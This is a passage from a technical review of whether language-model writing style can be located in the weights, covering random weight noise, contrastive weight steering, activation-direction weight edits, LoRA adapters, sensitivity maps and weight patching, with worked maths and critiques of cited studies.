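The sum runs over all the weights, so it splits into one part per layer. If 32 layers contribute equally, noise in a single layer must be $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times as strong as noise in the whole network to produce a change with the same distribution. A layer that contributes less needs stronger noise. For a single choice between two tokens, the location of the noise therefore only determines how strong it must be to have a given effect, as long as the approximation holds. Consistent with this, Dufour and colleagues selected among noise strengths from 0.002 to 0.032 when they perturbed only the last layer, compared with 0.001 for the whole network.

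In some locations, weight changes have little effect on the output for their size, and the reason can be traced. Changes to Q and K, for example, reach the output through the softmax that turns attention scores into proportions. If a head already attends almost entirely to one earlier token, small changes to the scores barely alter the proportions. This fits the weaker recovery from Q and K in the first layer, but the measured difference was modest.

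The argument covers one choice after one text, but a style involves many choices across many texts, where the location of a perturbation can matter. Suppose a perturbation adds $\Delta$ to a matrix that writes into the residual stream. If $a$ is the vector of activations that the matrix multiplies, the stream changes by $\Delta a$. A column of $\Delta$ has no effect when the corresponding neuron is inactive, so changing the output weights of a neuron that is active only in letters would not affect recipes, whereas a fixed bias on the logits would apply to both. The formula is therefore compatible with localised style, but it rules out inferring that a part of the network is special just because adding noise to it changed the output.

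Dufour and colleagues tested the approximation on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with 32 random perturbations. They ran the exact and approximate versions over the same fixed texts and looked at the positions where the noise had changed the top-scoring token. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the strength they used for noise in all the weights, the approximation predicted the same new token as the exact version 89.7% of the time. Agreement fell to 75.9% at 0.002, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006.

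Gan and Isola measured solution density and discordance at $\sigma = 0.005$. If their Qwen2.5 models behave like OLMo, the linear account would predict fewer than half of the changed tokens at that strength. The models differ, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The account has not been shown to explain the density result, and it fits better with the benchmark runs, which used strengths from 0.001 to 0.003. The test is also limited as evidence about style. It counts only positions where the real perturbation changed the top token, so it misses positions where the approximation wrongly predicts a change. It also uses fixed texts, whereas in free writing each changed token alters the input to every later step.

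Even perfect agreement would not make weight noise equivalent to a fixed list of favoured words, because $J(x)$ changes with the text. Dufour and colleagues say that the gains they studied do not require useful structure in the nearby weights, but that their findings do not rule it out. Their language experiments used models with up to seven billion weights, and larger models could behave differently. The natural control for a style-changing perturbation is a logit bias fitted to imitate it.

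### How one opening token can change the genre

A slight change in the logits can have a large effect on the output, as an invented example shows. A prompt asks for a piece of writing about a flood, and the model has two plausible opening tokens, with all others ignored for simplicity. "The" has a logit of 2.0 and usually begins a story, while "Dear" has a logit of 1.9 and usually begins a letter. At temperature zero, the model picks "The" and writes a story every time.

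Adding a bias of 0.3 to "Dear" raises its logit to 2.2, so at temperature zero the model always opens with "Dear". The model conditions each later token on the earlier ones, so the whole text becomes a letter, and it would even if the bias were removed after the first token.

Random sampling gives a much less dramatic picture. The probability of "Dear" was

$$\frac{e^{1.9}}{e^{2.0} + e^{1.9}} \approx 47.5\%,$$

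and with the bias it is

$$\frac{e^{2.2}}{e^{2.0} + e^{2.2}} \approx 55.0\%.$$

If 98% of texts that open with "Dear" are letters, compared with 1% of those that open with "The", the perturbation raises the share of letters from about 47% to 54% under sampling. At temperature zero, the same perturbation looks like a complete change of genre. Dufour and colleagues decoded their biased models at temperature zero. To measure how strongly a perturbation favours a genre, an experimenter should also sample, or read the probabilities of the opening tokens directly.

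Weight noise almost anywhere in the network can produce the same flip. Suppose that noise of strength 0.001 in layer 5 changes the gap between the two logits with a standard deviation of 0.3. "Dear" has to gain more than 0.1 to win, which happens in about 37% of random draws. The same noise in layer 20 gives a standard deviation of 0.15, and about 25% of draws turn the story into a letter. Doubling the noise in layer 20 raises its share to 37% as well. A map of the network based on the percentages at equal noise would still mark layer 5 as more important for letters, even though neither layer needs to contain anything related to letters beyond its influence on one close choice.

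In the same example, if a prompt gave "The" a lead of 3 logits, the noise in layer 5 would practically never produce a letter, because that would take a draw ten standard deviations out. If a perturbation acts only by reversing small logit gaps, it should change the genre mostly for prompts where the original model's top opening tokens were nearly tied. A perturbation that produces letters even when the original model was almost certain to write a story must be doing something more, such as changing how the model processes the prompt.

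Dufour and colleagues looked for shared structure among their 50 best Countdown perturbations by measuring the angles between them, and found the directions no more similar than random ones. That test has little power to detect shared structure. In a model with seven billion weights, if two perturbations each had a component of three standard deviations along the same useful direction, this would add only about 9 parts in seven billion to the cosine of the angle between them.

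Averaging the weights of the selected copies is a better test, because it keeps any component they share while the unrelated noise mostly cancels. When Dufour and colleagues did this, Countdown accuracy was 68.4%, barely above the original model's 66.6%. This is evidence against a shared direction for Countdown skill, or at least against one that selection on 200 problems could find. The same test would take little compute for genre. If 50 noisy copies that each write letters average to a model that also writes letters, they share something, though it might only be a change that makes "Dear" more likely.

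### Comparing noise with a trained push

A perturbation could also act between these extremes, by moving the model's internal state in a constant direction. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) kept all the original weights fixed and trained a shift adapter, which adds one vector per layer to the residual stream, the same vector at every position and for every input. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks with 18 models, shift adapters averaged 74.6%, compared with 62.0% for the original models and 74.5% for LoRA adapters, which train a low-rank change to the weight matrices.

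Adding a constant vector to the network's internal state can do more than adding a constant bias to the logits. Later layers combine the vector with the input, so its effect can differ between texts. Gröger and colleagues argue that the model already has the relevant ability and the vector only activates it. On this view, a noisy copy does well when its noise happens to shift the internal state in about the right direction. How often that happens depends on how closely the shift has to match that direction.

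They tested this explanation with a random search over nine behaviours, four of which concern the manner or language of the answer: writing in bullet points, answering in French, talking like a pirate, and playing a grumpy critic. This is the closest experiment in this debate to a test of style under random weight noise. For each model and behaviour, they drew 300 noisy copies at each of three noise strengths, chose the 20 best on 32 prompts, and scored those again on 64 new prompts. A copy counted as an expert if it remained fluent and scored at least 0.10 higher than the original.

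On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models. Among the stylistic behaviours, it found experts at bullet points in four models, but found none at French, pirate talk or the grumpy critic. To measure how precise the weight change has to be, Gröger and colleagues varied the length and direction of each trained shift and recorded the range over which it kept at least half its effect. French, the pirate and the critic had the narrowest ranges of the nine behaviours. Across all nine, the search found experts in 17% of the quarter of cases with the widest ranges and in none of the quarter with the narrowest.

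This supports their explanation, but the threshold of 0.10 is much harder to reach for some behaviours than for others. Trained shifts scored 0.89 on bullet points, 0.43 on French, 0.29 on the pirate and 0.19 on the critic. If the search used the same scale, a noisy copy needed only about a ninth of the trained effect to count as an expert at bullet points, but more than half of it to count as a grumpy critic. The search was also small compared with Gan and Isola's 5,000 draws. Noisy copies with a weak pirate style may be more common than the result suggests.

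On GSM8K, Gröger and colleagues also compared the direction in which each expert's noise changed the model's internal state with the direction in which training changed it. The median cosine over 328 experts was 0.23, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. They take this as a sign that experts and trained shifts arrive at the same state, but a cosine of 0.23 supports only a partial overlap, with most of a typical expert's change in other directions.

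A further result sits awkwardly with the idea that adaptation is just a preference for certain words. On six tasks, LoRA adapters kept 83% of their gain when Gröger and colleagues switched them on only while the model read the prompt, and 12% when they were on only while it wrote the answer. A logit bias acts only during writing. Trained adapters may well differ from random noise here, and the six tasks did not test style. But it would be easy to apply the same switch to a noisy copy that writes letters. If the copy still writes them when the noise is present only during reading, a fixed list of favoured words cannot be the explanation. (The first output token needs care, because the model computes its logits at the last position of the prompt, so a switch set to "reading" would still let the noise act on that choice.)

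The pattern across behaviours also fits the opening-token account. Chat models often use bullet points without being asked, so a list is probably a close competitor to ordinary paragraphs at the start of many answers. Answering an English question in French or in pirate speech is not. Small random weight changes would then produce lists far more often than French or pirate speech. Gröger and colleagues didn't measure how close the competing openings were, but anyone with the same models could measure it from the logits before adding noise.

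## Edits designed to change style

In the search by Gröger and colleagues, adding random noise to the weights produced bullet points in a few models but never pirate speech. Researchers who want a particular style therefore design the weight change. They can fine-tune two copies of a model toward opposite styles and subtract one copy's weights from the other's, or find a direction in the model's activations and write it into the weights. These methods usually fix in advance which weights will change, so their success is only weak evidence about where style is located in the model.

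### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

The forum post *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method called contrastive weight steering:

1. Give the model a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) asking for a trait, and collect its answers to simple questions. Do the same with a prompt asking for the opposite trait.
2. Delete the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, which gives the weights $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$.
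3. Subtract them to get $w = \theta_+ - \theta_-$.
4. Add a multiple of $w$ to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it.

The subtraction matters because fine-tuning on any set of short answers also changes a model in ways unrelated to the trait, such as by shortening everything it writes. Both copies undergo these changes, so subtracting largely cancels them. The post's tests cover traits such as sycophancy, which affect both what a model says and how it says it. In these tests, weight steering did better than adding a vector to the activations, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. The advantage may be smaller for tone alone.

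Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, applied similar arithmetic to style. They trained pairs of LoRA adapters on Llama2-7b for simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour, one adapter for each end of each scale. If $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ are the two weight changes and $\theta_0$ the original weights, their intermediate models have the weights

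$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \alpha\Delta_+ + (1-\alpha)\Delta_- = \theta_0 + \Delta_- + \alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-).$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 adds more and more of the same contrastive difference.

They had each model continue 1,000 story prompts three times and scored the results with trained classifiers. For comparison, they fine-tuned other models directly on mixtures of the two datasets, such as half formal and half informal text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intermediate models' scores differed from those of the mixture-trained models by 0.051 on average, ranging from 0.006 for formality to 0.105 for humour. The gap was 0.109 for a method that adds the difference between the two fine-tuned models' logits to the original model's logits. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed as $\alpha$ moved from one fine-tuned model to the other, but it rose sharply and the style scores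 became erratic when $\alpha$ went below about −1 or above about 2.

The edits may have changed more than style. The "simple" adapter was trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and the "complex" one on chapters of novels, so the training texts also differ in subject and vocabulary. The classifiers were trained on other texts from the same datasets, so their scores could reflect any of these differences.

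The styles mostly didn't interfere with each other. When Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis mixed two attributes equally and varied one over its full range, the average shift in the other's score never exceeded 0.038. They suggest this is because the weight changes for different styles are nearly orthogonal. That doesn't establish that each style has its own place in the weights, because orthogonal changes can alter the same weights, as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ do. Unrelated changes to millions of weights are also nearly always close to orthogonal.

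Orthogonality also does not guarantee that two changes have separate functions. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, argue that a style adapter could be orthogonal to a content adapter and still rely on activations that correlate with content. To reduce this reliance, they use a language model to rewrite the training passages as style-neutral statements, then train a diagnostic adapter on those statements and find the input directions it responds to most strongly. They project the activations away from these directions while training the style adapter. They report that their method imitates authors more closely than earlier methods and adheres better to the requested content. The method assumes that style and content are partly but not fully separate in the activations.

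### Writing a direction into the weights

Xu and Sheng start from activations instead of fine-tuned models. They run a model on 10,000 harmless instructions, with and without a system prompt that asks for a style such as pessimism, and record the residual stream at the last token of the input. In each layer, the average difference between the two recordings, rescaled to length 1, is a candidate direction for that style. They leave out the first and last 5% of layers, try each remaining candidate, and have GPT-4 choose the most effective one. If $v$ is the chosen direction, they replace every matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream with

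$$W' = W + \alpha\, v v^{\top} W.$$

The best strength $\alpha$ was usually between 1.1 and 1.4. The direction comes from one layer, but the trial and final edits change every layer. Finding that layer 15 supplies the best direction for pessimism would therefore not show that pessimism depends on layer 15's weights.

The edit reduced the quality of answers somewhat. Across eight styles, GPT-4's rating of the Llama-3 model's answers fell from 7.89 to 7.13 out of 10. Poetic style and rap are the closest of the eight to genres. For poetic style, GPT-4 judged 92% of responses to be in style, and the rating fell from 7.85 to 7.17. GPT-4 was told to consider style as well as accuracy and helpfulness, so the lower ratings don't measure only lost accuracy and helpfulness. Scores on separate tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly fell by about a point or less, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests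 whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 3.4 points for both Llama-3 and Qwen2.5.

Xu and Sheng say their edit achieves much better style adherence than a system prompt, but their table shows 95% for the edit and 99% for the prompt. The edit also failed at detailed characters, such as a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids. Xu and Sheng conclude that it can only activate patterns the model already has.

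Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used the same kind of edit to make five models write more briefly. They found the direction by contrasting prompts for brief answers with prompts for long ones, then chose a separate strength for each layer because a strength of 1 everywhere produced degenerate text. The average response fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. However, every test prompt already ended with an instruction to answer very briefly, so the result shows that the edit strengthened the models' response to that instruction. It doesn't show that the edit would make a model terse without being asked.

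### How a weight edit can equal an activation edit

A matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a$ into the output $Wa$. If $v$ has length 1, the part of the output that points along $v$ is $v(v^{\top}Wa)$. Subtracting it gives

$$Wa - v v^{\top} W a = (W - v v^{\top} W)\,a.$$

Removing the component along $v$ from the output of $W$, for every input, is the same as replacing $W$ with $W' = W - v v^{\top} W$. The output of $W'$ has no component along $v$, since $v^{\top}v = 1$ and therefore $v^{\top}W' = v^{\top}W - (v^{\top}v)\,v^{\top}W = 0$.

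In two dimensions, take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v v^{\top} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then

$$v v^{\top} W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $a = (1, 2)$, the original matrix produced $(5, 3)$, which is the sum of $(4, 4)$ along $v$ and $(1, -1)$ perpendicular to it. The edited matrix produces only $(1, -1)$. The second column of $W$ is now zero because it pointed entirely along $v$. If $v$ were a direction for formality, this matrix could no longer make the stream more or less formal.

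Other matrices could still write $v$ to the residual stream. To remove it completely, one has to edit everything that writes to the stream, namely the token embeddings and the O and Down matrices in every layer. A style could therefore correspond to a single direction without being stored in one place in the weights, because many layers can each write part of it.

With a plus sign, the edit multiplies the part along $v$ by $1+\alpha$ and leaves the rest alone. For $\alpha = 1.2$, the example's output becomes $(8.8, 8.8) + (1, -1) = (9.8, 7.8)$. An output with no part along $v$ would stay the same, and one that pointed away from $v$ would point away more strongly. As Glass and colleagues note, amplification cannot introduce a feature that isn't already present. It can turn neutral prose pessimistic only if the matrices' outputs already have some part along the pessimistic direction, which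 fits the failure with the botanist.

No change to $W$, however, can add the same vector to every output, because a matrix always turns a zero input into a zero output. A bias term, a learned vector that some layers add after the multiplication, could do this, but Llama's layers have none. A change to $W$ can still approximate a constant addition if some part of $a$ is nearly constant.

Conversely, any change $\Delta W$ has the same effect as adding $\Delta W a$ to the matrix's output, but this vector generally depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar relation for a whole MLP block with input $h$ and an intermediate vector $m$ that Down multiplies. For small changes, altering Gate and Up has an effect of the same form as shifting $h$. Altering Down adds a further term, $\Delta W_{\text{Down}}\,m$, which a shift after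 the block can account for but a shift before it cannot.

The equivalence is limited because scaling or rotating the residual stream after the block also changes what earlier layers put there, whereas a change to Down affects only what this block adds. The experiments by Adila and colleagues concern task accuracy, but the algebra applies to style as well. The equivalence also makes the location of a style ambiguous, since changing Gate, changing Up and shifting the activations can all have much the same effect on the text.

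### When an adapter only adds a vector

A LoRA adapter changes a matrix by $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. That number is the adapter's rank, and it limits how many independent directions the change can write. With rank 1, the change is a column vector $b$ times a row vector $w^{\top}$, so it adds

$$\Delta W a = b\,(w^{\top}a).$$

The adapter always adds a multiple of $b$, but the multiple, $w^{\top}a$, depends on the input. If $w^{\top}a$ is about 2 in letters and 0 in recipes, the adapter changes only letters. If it is about 2 everywhere, the adapter only adds the constant vector $2b$.

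Adapters with higher ranks can be just as simple. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B for tasks unrelated to style, such as choosing risky or safe options. They recorded the vectors that the adapters added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. For most tasks, nearly all of these vectors lay along one line, with cosines close to 1 in absolute value. Replacing the adapter for a numerical function with one constant vector produced much of the same behaviour, though less reliably.

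They also trained adapters on one layer at a time. For risky and safe choices, an adapter in any single layer from about 20 to 30 did as well as adapters in all layers. Layer 22 gave the best result, but since other layers also worked, this doesn't show that the model's tendency towards risky or safe choices is located there. The vectors weren't unique either. On the function task, training from different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

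An exploratory search on Qwen1.5-14B came closer to style. The experimenter fine-tuned the model 20 times with a rank-2 adapter in every layer, rewarding it for departing from its usual output while staying confident in its predictions. The search did not target any particular behaviour. After each run, the experimenter replaced the adapters with their average effect on the activations, had another model describe how each version differed from the original, and scored how well the descriptions matched.

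Five of the 20 vectors matched their adapters closely by the experimenter's standard. Three of these clearly controlled a behaviour: asking follow-up questions, preaching, or showing empathy. Subtracting a fourth vector made the model write alliterative, poetic text. But the scores for all 20 ranged only from about 0.71 to 0.86, and one vector that scored 0.80 failed to reproduce its adapters' obvious rudeness. The proportion therefore depends heavily on the cutoff for a close match, and a quarter is only a rough estimate from one model.

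Different vectors can again work about equally well for an author's style. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write scientific abstracts in the style of particular authors. They made one kind of vector by subtracting the activations for the model's own neutral abstract from those for the author's abstract of the same paper, and added it in layers 18 to 20. They trained a network to predict the other kind from three sample abstracts, and added those vectors in all 36 layers. The two kinds were nearly orthogonal but reached similar style accuracy. Popp and colleagues conclude that controlling style here doesn't require one particular axis.

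That conclusion may be too strong. Suppose each vector has a cosine of 0.3 with a single direction that controls style, and the rest of each vector has no effect on style. The cosine between the two vectors would be only about $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, even though both change style through the same direction. One test would be to remove from each vector the part it shares with the other and check whether the style effect survives. The style measure is also coarse. It attributes 53.2% of genuine abstracts to the right author, but also 31.0% of abstracts that the model wrote with no information about the author's style, because authors tend to write about their own topics.

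### An edit to the output embeddings alone

An older result shows how late in the network an edit can act. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, changed only the last step of the computation. There the model compares its final internal vector $c$ with an output embedding $e_v$ for each token $v$ (here a token, not a direction), and the logit is $c^{\top}e_v$. Their method, LM-Steer, trains one matrix $M$ and replaces each embedding with $(I + \varepsilon M)e_v$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. The new logit is

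$$c^{\top}e_v + \varepsilon\, c^{\top} M e_v.$$

The added term depends on $c$, so it can favour "wonderful" in one context and "calm" in another, which a fixed logit bias cannot do. Changing $c$ to $(I + \varepsilon M^{\top})c$ and leaving the embeddings alone gives exactly the same logits, so the formula also describes an edit to the activations.

Han and colleagues tested LM-Steer on toxicity and sentiment, which are partly matters of tone and partly of content. They also trained a fixed logit bias for comparison. With a version of GPT-2 that has 762 million weights and positive sentiment as the target, the results were:

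| | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LM-Steer | 90.7% | 41.2% | 41.2 |
| Fixed logit bias | 86.4% | 25.6% | 99.5 |

After neutral prompts, the fixed bias did almost as well as LM-Steer. The gap was larger when the prompt's style was opposite to the target, and the fixed bias produced much less fluent text. On toxicity, the fixed bias produced more fluent text (a perplexity of 18.3 against 28.3), but LM-Steer produced toxic text less often. The continuations were at most 20 tokens long, so these tests don't measure whether either method would maintain a style over a whole letter or story.

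Han and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that a shift in style is equivalent to a linear map on the output embeddings. These embeddings are the last weights before the logits, so an edit there can use whatever the earlier layers have computed about the context. The matrix $M$ may only be selecting from distinctions that the rest of the network makes, so the proof doesn't imply that the output embeddings contain the model's knowledge of tone.

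### Low rank is not the same as localised

Rank limits how many independent directions a weight change can write, while localisation concerns which weights a function depends on. In the 2×2 example, the change $-vv^{\top}W$ has rank 1 but alters all four entries of the matrix. Xu and Sheng's edit is the same kind of change on a larger scale. In Llama-3 8B, a direction consists of 4,096 numbers, but writing it into the O and Down matrices of all 32 layers changes about 2.4 billion weights, roughly 30% of the model.

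Conversely, a change confined to a small area of a matrix can have a higher rank. Setting every weight in one of Zephyr's small verse-writing blocks to a single value can produce a change of rank up to 64. The Zephyr edit alters far fewer weights than the edit of Xu and Sheng, which has a lower rank within each matrix.

If a low-rank edit can make a model's answers formal on many topics using just one direction, the later layers must respond to that direction fairly consistently, and formality can be controlled simply through the activations. But the weights that respond to that direction could be spread over the whole network. A low-rank adapter is even weaker evidence of modularity, because LoRA imposes the low rank before training begins. The Gemma result was surprising because adapters allowed 64 directions used about one.

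Restricting an edit to a few layers narrows down where intervention is enough to change style. Popp and colleagues found that adapters in a subset of the middle layers gave better results than adapters throughout the model, but they attribute this to the restriction acting as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting. Even if regularisation played no part, the result would show only where adapters can usefully influence style, not where the model normally produces it.

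An edit can also remain in the weights after further training while the style it produced disappears. When Glass and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models on ordinary instruction data, the three Llama models kept giving short responses. SOLAR-10.7B went from 72.1 tokens per response back to 128.2, slightly above its original 126.5, although the edited direction had recovered at most 0.1% of the way to its original strength. The training may not have cancelled the edit's effect, because the comparison lacks an unedited SOLAR with the same fine-tuning. If that model wrote 180 tokens per response, the edit would still be shortening SOLAR's answers.

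To find out which layers normally produce a style, a researcher would have to remove the direction $v$ from one layer's matrices at a time, ask the model for that style, and see which removals prevent it. If removing $v$ from any single layer makes little difference but removing it from all of them does, then either the style is distributed across layers or the layers can substitute for each other, even though a rank-1 edit controls the style.

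## Mapping sensitive weights and testing whether they cluster

A sensitivity map is similar to removing a direction from one layer at a time, which takes a few dozen runs of the model, but it works at a much finer scale. It scores every weight, or every small group of weights, by its effect on some measure of style. A researcher can then check whether the highest scores cluster in one part of the network. Both steps can mislead, because scores that take little compute miss some weights that matter, and high scores often cluster in particular rows, columns and layers for reasons unrelated to style.

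### Scoring every weight

Let $S(\theta)$ be a measure of style that the model can compute without sampling, such as the log-probability of a letter minus that of a story containing the same facts. The most direct score for a weight $\theta_j$ is the change in $S$ when a researcher sets that weight to zero:

$$I_j = \left|S(\theta) - S(\theta \mid \theta_j = 0)\right|.$$

Exact ablation needs a separate run for every weight. At one second per run, fully mapping a model with seven billion weights would take about 220 years.

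The usual shortcut is the first-order approximation that Dufour and colleagues used for random noise. Deleting a weight changes it by $\Delta\theta_j = -\theta_j$, so its score is $|g_j\theta_j|$, where $g_j = \partial S/\partial\theta_j$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all seven billion values of $g_j$ for a text with roughly as much computation as three ordinary runs.

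The shortcut treats $S$ as linear between the current weight and zero. If $S = -(w-2)^2$ and $w = 2$ after training, the gradient and the score are both zero, although deleting $w$ would lower $S$ by 4. Backups cause a different error. Take $S = \max(u, v)$ with $u = 1$ and $v = 0.9$. The first-order score is 1 for $u$ and 0 for $v$, but deleting $u$ lowers $S$ by only 0.1 because $S$ then equals $v$. Deleting both lowers $S$ by 1. The first-order score for $v$ and exact ablation of $v$ alone both give 0, so neither measures how much $S$ depends on $v$ once $u$ is deleted.

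Fisher information is a third score. It averages the squared gradient of the log-probability over texts $y$ that the model itself generates:

$$F_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right].$$

A small change to a weight shifts the model's output distribution by about $\tfrac12 F_j(\Delta\theta_j)^2$, measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Fisher information, $F_j$, averages squared gradients, so gradients of 3 and −3 on two texts give 9, whereas averaging them before squaring would give 0. Each text's gradient therefore has to be computed and squared separately. Because the approximation holds only for small changes, Fisher information can badly misjudge the effect of deleting a weight. It also measures every change in the model's predictions, whether of style, fact or grammar, so it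 is more useful as a baseline than as a map of style. A weight that scores high on $S$ but has ordinary Fisher information is a better candidate for a style-specific weight than one that scores high on both.

### Moving weights between two versions of a model

Deleting weights puts a model in a state that training never produced. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this by copying weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. They apply the method to six formatting instructions from IFEval, including writing in capitals, avoiding commas, adding a title and wrapping the answer in quotation marks. These instructions concern style in the broad sense, but not genre.

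They copy one component at a time, either an attention head (its Q and O weights) or an MLP neuron (its input weights in Gate and Up and its output weights in Down). Then they need to know whether the copied weights helped. Instead of scoring generated text, they use a direction $v$ in the residual stream, the average difference that the instruction makes to the tuned model's activations at one position. They choose the layer where adding this direction to the base model best restores the format. If $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between model $M$'s activation and $v$ on prompt $x$, the score of component $c$ is

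$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}+c}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right].$$

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the component closes a quarter of the gap between the two models. On a prompt where the models hardly differ, dividing by the gap can turn a trivial change into a very large ratio.

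The first-order version sums $g_p\,\Delta\theta_p$ over the component's weights, where $\Delta\theta_p$ is now the difference between the tuned and base weights. Sun and colleagues timed both versions on three RTX 4090 graphics cards and compared the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons from each version. The figures are averages over the six tasks.

| Model | Exact patching of neurons | First-order score | Overlap of the two lists |
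|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

The approximate score finds half of the 1,000 neurons on the exact list, whereas two random lists of 1,000 from the 13B model's roughly 550,000 neurons would share about two. Sun and colleagues use the score to pick candidates and then patch those exactly, but the exact check cannot recover neurons that the first step left out.

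For the instruction to write in capitals, copying weights pointed mainly to neurons in early layers, whereas copying activations from one model's run into the other's pointed to attention heads in the middle layers. The likely explanation is that a head can carry a signal that other weights created, so copying the head's activations restores the signal, but copying its weights does little. A map of activations and a map of weights can therefore differ even when both are correct.

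The early neurons also seemed to have a joint effect. Removing a fairly small set could make the format collapse, although no single neuron accounted for it. Scoring neurons one at a time will tend to underestimate the importance of such a group, as in the example with $u$ and $v$. The top components for different formats overlapped little, and restoring 2,000 early neurons found for one format usually helped that format most.

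This is some of the better evidence that control over a format depends on identifiable weights. But the score locates where instruction tuning made a difference, which may not be where the base model stores what it had already learned about capitals and titles. Sun and colleagues also chose these six tasks because $v$ worked reliably for them, while the directions for the remaining IFEval tasks were too weak to use. This selection may have excluded formats that are hard to locate because their control is spread across many weights.

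### What can count as a cluster

On a heatmap of a weight matrix, sensitive weights that lie side by side look like a cluster. For neurons, this appearance means nothing. Let an MLP block compute $W_{\text{Down}}\,f(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $f$ acts on each neuron separately. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the neurons, then

$$(W_{\text{Down}}P^{\top})\,f(PW_{\text{in}}x) = W_{\text{Down}}P^{\top}P\,f(W_{\text{in}}x) = W_{\text{Down}}\,f(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

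Neurons can be reordered without changing the model's output, so neurons 500 and 501 are no closer to each other than neurons 500 and 9,000. In a gated block like Zephyr's, the same reordering has to apply to Gate and Up. The coordinates of the residual stream can also be reordered, provided every matrix that reads or writes them changes to match.

In a reordered copy of Zephyr that produces exactly the same texts, the weights of a verse-writing block could be scattered across the whole matrix. A screen of square blocks might then never alter them together, because the blocks are chosen for experimental convenience and are not parts of the model.

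Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested whether the largest weights in a model need to be trained together with their neighbours in the matrix. Training only the largest weights of OLMo-1B lowered its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 60.65% to about 25%, the level of guessing. When they also trained the eight weights around each one, accuracy stayed at about 25%. However, only four of those eight neighbours share a row or column with the central weight, so the test gives little information about the weights that interact with it.

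Renumbering the neurons doesn't separate weights that share a layer, head, row or column. In the Down matrix, each column contains one neuron's output weights. Row numbers have the same meaning in every layer because they refer to coordinates of the shared residual stream, but column numbers don't, since neuron 500 in layer 3 has no special relation to neuron 500 in layer 4.

Even a row is a less basic unit than it looks. Many models use RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream by its overall size before each block. Once the norm's own weights have been folded into the matrices that follow, one can rotate the whole stream and counter-rotate the matrices without changing the model's function. This would spread the weights of a single row over many rows. A few coordinates do stand out in real models, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes this alignment with particular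 coordinates to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights in training, and not to the architecture. A cluster along one row could therefore be a by-product of the training method.

A graph of connections avoids this dependence on coordinates. Suppose an early neuron writes the vector $d$ to the stream, and a later neuron reads from the stream with the weight vector $u$. Their direct connection has strength $u^{\top}d$, which does not change under reordering or rotation. If sensitive neurons connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network, they form a cluster that could matter for function. Some strong connections are only interference weights, so it is better to count each connection in proportion to how often the model uses it.

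### Clusters that have nothing to do with style

The form of the gradient alone produces stripes. If a matrix $W$ multiplies the input $a$, and $\delta_i$ is the gradient of $S$ with respect to output $i$, then on a single token

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,a_j.$$

An unusually large input $a_j$ raises the gradients throughout column $j$, and a large $\delta_i$ raises those throughout row $i$. Averaging over tokens blurs this pattern but doesn't remove it, so one should expect a striped map for letters, arithmetic or anything else.

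The inputs that cause the strongest stripes come from massive activations, extremely large values at a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream, mostly at the first token. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they emerge abruptly within one layer, so that layer could stand out on a map regardless of what the map measures. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how normalisation turns the affected tokens into sparse, nearly constant input vectors, so the matrices that follow receive almost the same large inputs on every text.

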